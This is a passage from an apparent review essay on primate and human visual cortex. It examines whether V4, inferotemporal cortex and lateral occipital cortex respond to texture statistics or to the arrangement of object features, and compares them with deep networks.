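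For each feature map, DISTS compares the two images' average activations, which reflect texture, and how well their activations agree position by position, which reflects structure. The structure comparison may explain the abrupt change. Suppose a feature map has activations (0, 3, 0, 0) for a photograph, (0, 0, 3, 0) for a light scramble and (0, 0, 0, 3) for a full scramble. All three have the same average, but the light scramble agrees with the photograph position by position as poorly as the full scramble does, because both scrambles move the feature from its original place.

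DISTS reproduces this part of V4's behaviour using feature maps from a network trained to name objects, so those maps evidently retain enough information about position to do this. This makes it harder to conclude that networks are insensitive to arrangement. As with the fMRI responses, the result depends on how the experimenter reads the representation.

The match between V4 and DISTS does not show that V4 computes anything like DISTS. Other measures that compare sparse features point by point might match V4 equally well. DISTS was also fitted to human judgements, so some of its information about human vision comes from those judgements rather than from the network alone.

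The difference between V4 responses to photographs and scrambles grew gradually, peaked 190 milliseconds after the response began, and lasted for hundreds of milliseconds after the neurons responded to the image's disappearance. Lieber, Oleskiw and colleagues suggest that this difference may come from recurrent processing, which a purely feedforward network lacks.

### How well networks predict V4

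Yerxa and colleagues used the same recordings, with 211 V4 neurons and 480 images, to test how well their layerwise model and several comparison networks predicted V4 responses at each degree of scrambling. The pooling windows ranged from zero, which leaves the photograph unchanged, to the size that gives a full scramble. Predictions became much worse once the windows were wider than 1.6 degrees of the visual field. The models generally shared this pattern, so it doesn't depend on one kind of training.

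This may be because the images cause less variation for a model to predict, as with V2's responses to noise. That explanation is simpler than a failure of networks to handle texture, which would be odd given how strongly many of them rely on it. Suppose the random variation left in a neuron's averaged responses has a variance of 1. If the images caused a variance of 4, a perfect model would have a correlation of √(4/5), or 0.89, with the recordings. If the images caused a variance of only 1, the correlation would be √(1/2), or 0.71. The V4 scores therefore need the same correction for random variation as the V2 scores.

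A model can predict V4's responses to lightly scrambled images well without sharing V4's sensitivity to light scrambling. If scrambling removed two spikes from a neuron's response to every image, a model that ignored scrambling would correlate equally well with the responses to photographs and to scrambles. To test sensitivity to arrangement, a researcher has to compare the predicted and recorded changes in response between each photograph and its scramble.

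### Texture and shape in IT

Inferotemporal cortex (IT) comes after V4 in the visual pathway, so it is a natural place to look for representations of whole objects. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* describes recordings from IT in macaques shown new objects whose shape, texture and pose varied independently. A decoder recovered both shape and texture from the neurons' responses, but texture more accurately.

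The researchers then used the IT responses to do a matching task in which one option shared the sample's shape and the other shared its texture. Matches based on these responses consistently favored texture, about as strongly as those based on deep networks. People rely more on shape, so the researchers suggest that further processing, perhaps beyond IT, produces people's preference for shape.

As in Jagadeesh and Gardner's study, information about shape is present but has less influence on how similar two responses are overall. The matching result therefore has the same weakness, since a later area could give the shape information more weight. The result may also depend on the objects, because making the textures more alike or the shapes more different could shift the balance. Shape is also a broader property than arrangement, so a neuron could use a single curve to tell two outlines apart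 without registering how the parts of an object fit together.

Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, chose images based on neurons' responses instead of selecting them in advance. They recorded from V1, V4 and the posterior part of IT in macaques and ran two searches at once for each recording site. One search used DeePSim, which generates texture-like pictures without coherent objects, and the other used BigGAN, which generates realistic pictures centred on an object. After each round, the program created new pictures based on those that had produced the most firing.

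The main analysis covers 154 pairs of searches in two monkeys. The table shows how many searches raised the firing rate significantly.

| Area | Texture-like pictures | Object-like pictures |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

At the end of the searches, texture-like pictures drove neurons in V1 and V4 more strongly than object-like ones, but the difference was not significant in posterior IT. The two pictures found for one site usually looked different overall but shared a local feature. In one case, the object search produced a bird-like animal and the texture search produced a brown curved surface resembling the edge of the bird's neck. Both evoked about the same firing rate.

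DeePSim is more flexible than BigGAN, so the comparison does not isolate the difference between textures and objects. DeePSim is controlled by 4,096 numbers, against 256 for BigGAN, and it reconstructs ordinary photographs more faithfully. With a generator that always draws an object, it may be hard to produce an edge at the precise position a V1 neuron prefers. The object-like pictures also evoked more firing at the start of the searches in all three areas, which left less room for improvement. The results from posterior IT are more informative, because DeePSim's flexibility gave it no significant advantage there.

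When Wang and Ponce ran the searches on units in convolutional networks, the texture generator produced higher activations in every layer they tested, including the object-classification layer. Posterior IT differs in this respect, but neurons that respond to local features largely regardless of the whole object would be expected to respond equally to a bird and to a fragment of its neck.

Neurons in posterior IT responded more to the texture-like pictures at first and more to the object-like ones later. Together with the slow signal in V4, this suggests that the same neurons may respond mainly to local features at first and then become more sensitive to larger structure. fMRI adds up activity over seconds, so it would mix the two stages. An observer model built only from the neurons' later responses might find the real object more often.

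### Objects matched on texture statistics in people

The idea that responses to objects partly reflect texture predates these experiments. Researchers usually identify the human lateral occipital cortex (LO) by its stronger response to intact objects than to scrambled ones or other controls. In *Smooth versus Textured Surfaces*, Echavarria, Nasr and Tootell (2016) used texture statistics to investigate which image features LO responds to most strongly.

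They measured 2,457 Portilla–Simoncelli statistics in 32 pictures of objects and in versions cut into a 32-by-32 grid and shuffled. They then placed 300 new objects on the line between the averages of the two groups:

position = (x − s)·(o − s) / ‖o − s‖²

Here x is the list of statistics for a new object, s is the average for the scrambled pictures and o is the average for the intact ones. An object's position is 0 if its statistics equal s and 1 if they equal o. The 16 objects with the highest positions had mostly smooth surfaces, and the 16 with the lowest had textured ones. In 12 people, LO responded more to the smooth objects, although both groups were intact, ordinary objects.

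Shuffled pictures are therefore as ambiguous a control for LO as for networks. Cutting up a picture adds edges, so a region that responds more to smooth surfaces will respond more to the intact picture even if the arrangement of features doesn't affect its response.

Echavarria and colleagues also synthesized meaningless images from the statistics of the intact and the shuffled objects, and LO again responded more to the smoother ones. The images made from intact objects had irregular outlines while the others were square, so outline could account for some of the difference. Their experiment with faces is better controlled. LO and the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, both responded more to computer-generated faces without freckles than to the same faces with freckles, even though the arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth was identical.

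Later researchers made texforms, synthetic images that keep some of an object's texture and coarse form but that people usually cannot name. In people, texforms still evoke responses along the whole pathway for object vision, and the large-scale layout of these responses is similar to that for the original pictures. *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization* (2023) similarly reports that, in macaques, the pattern of activity across neurons in V1 and V4 was strongly correlated between a picture and its texform.

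Average responses were slightly stronger for the original pictures, whereas Lieber and colleagues found no difference in V4. The two studies used different images and kinds of synthesis, which may explain the discrepancy. A high correlation does not rule out sensitivity to arrangement, because texforms preserve an object's rough layout, and a small but consistent difference in responses could still be enough to identify which version the animal had seen.

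### Coarse and fine categories

How much arrangement matters depends on what the observer has to decide. In *Using texture synthesis to identify the features*, Henderson, Wehbe and Tarr (2024) used the method of Gatys and colleagues to make images that matched photographs of objects at several depths of a network. Participants online then judged either a coarse category or a finer one. They became more accurate as the matched features became more complex. With the simplest images, they did better on coarse categories than on fine ones, and they recognised some natural categories, such as "insect" and "vegetable", more often than chance.

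Henderson, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Cortical representations supporting coarse and fine object categorization*, combined similar tests with fMRI. Colour images were easier to categorize than grey ones, and natural objects were easier than artificial ones. A classifier could distinguish both coarse and fine categories from responses in higher visual cortex, though less accurately for the synthetic images than for the originals. It could decode coarse categories above chance even for the simplest synthetic images.

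An area that separates animals from vehicles may therefore be responding to differences in their surface statistics. This is why Jagadeesh and Gardner's observer models could categorize well and still fail to find the real object. A better check on signal quality would use fine categories with similar surfaces, such as two kinds of bird with the same plumage, so that telling them apart also required information about shape.
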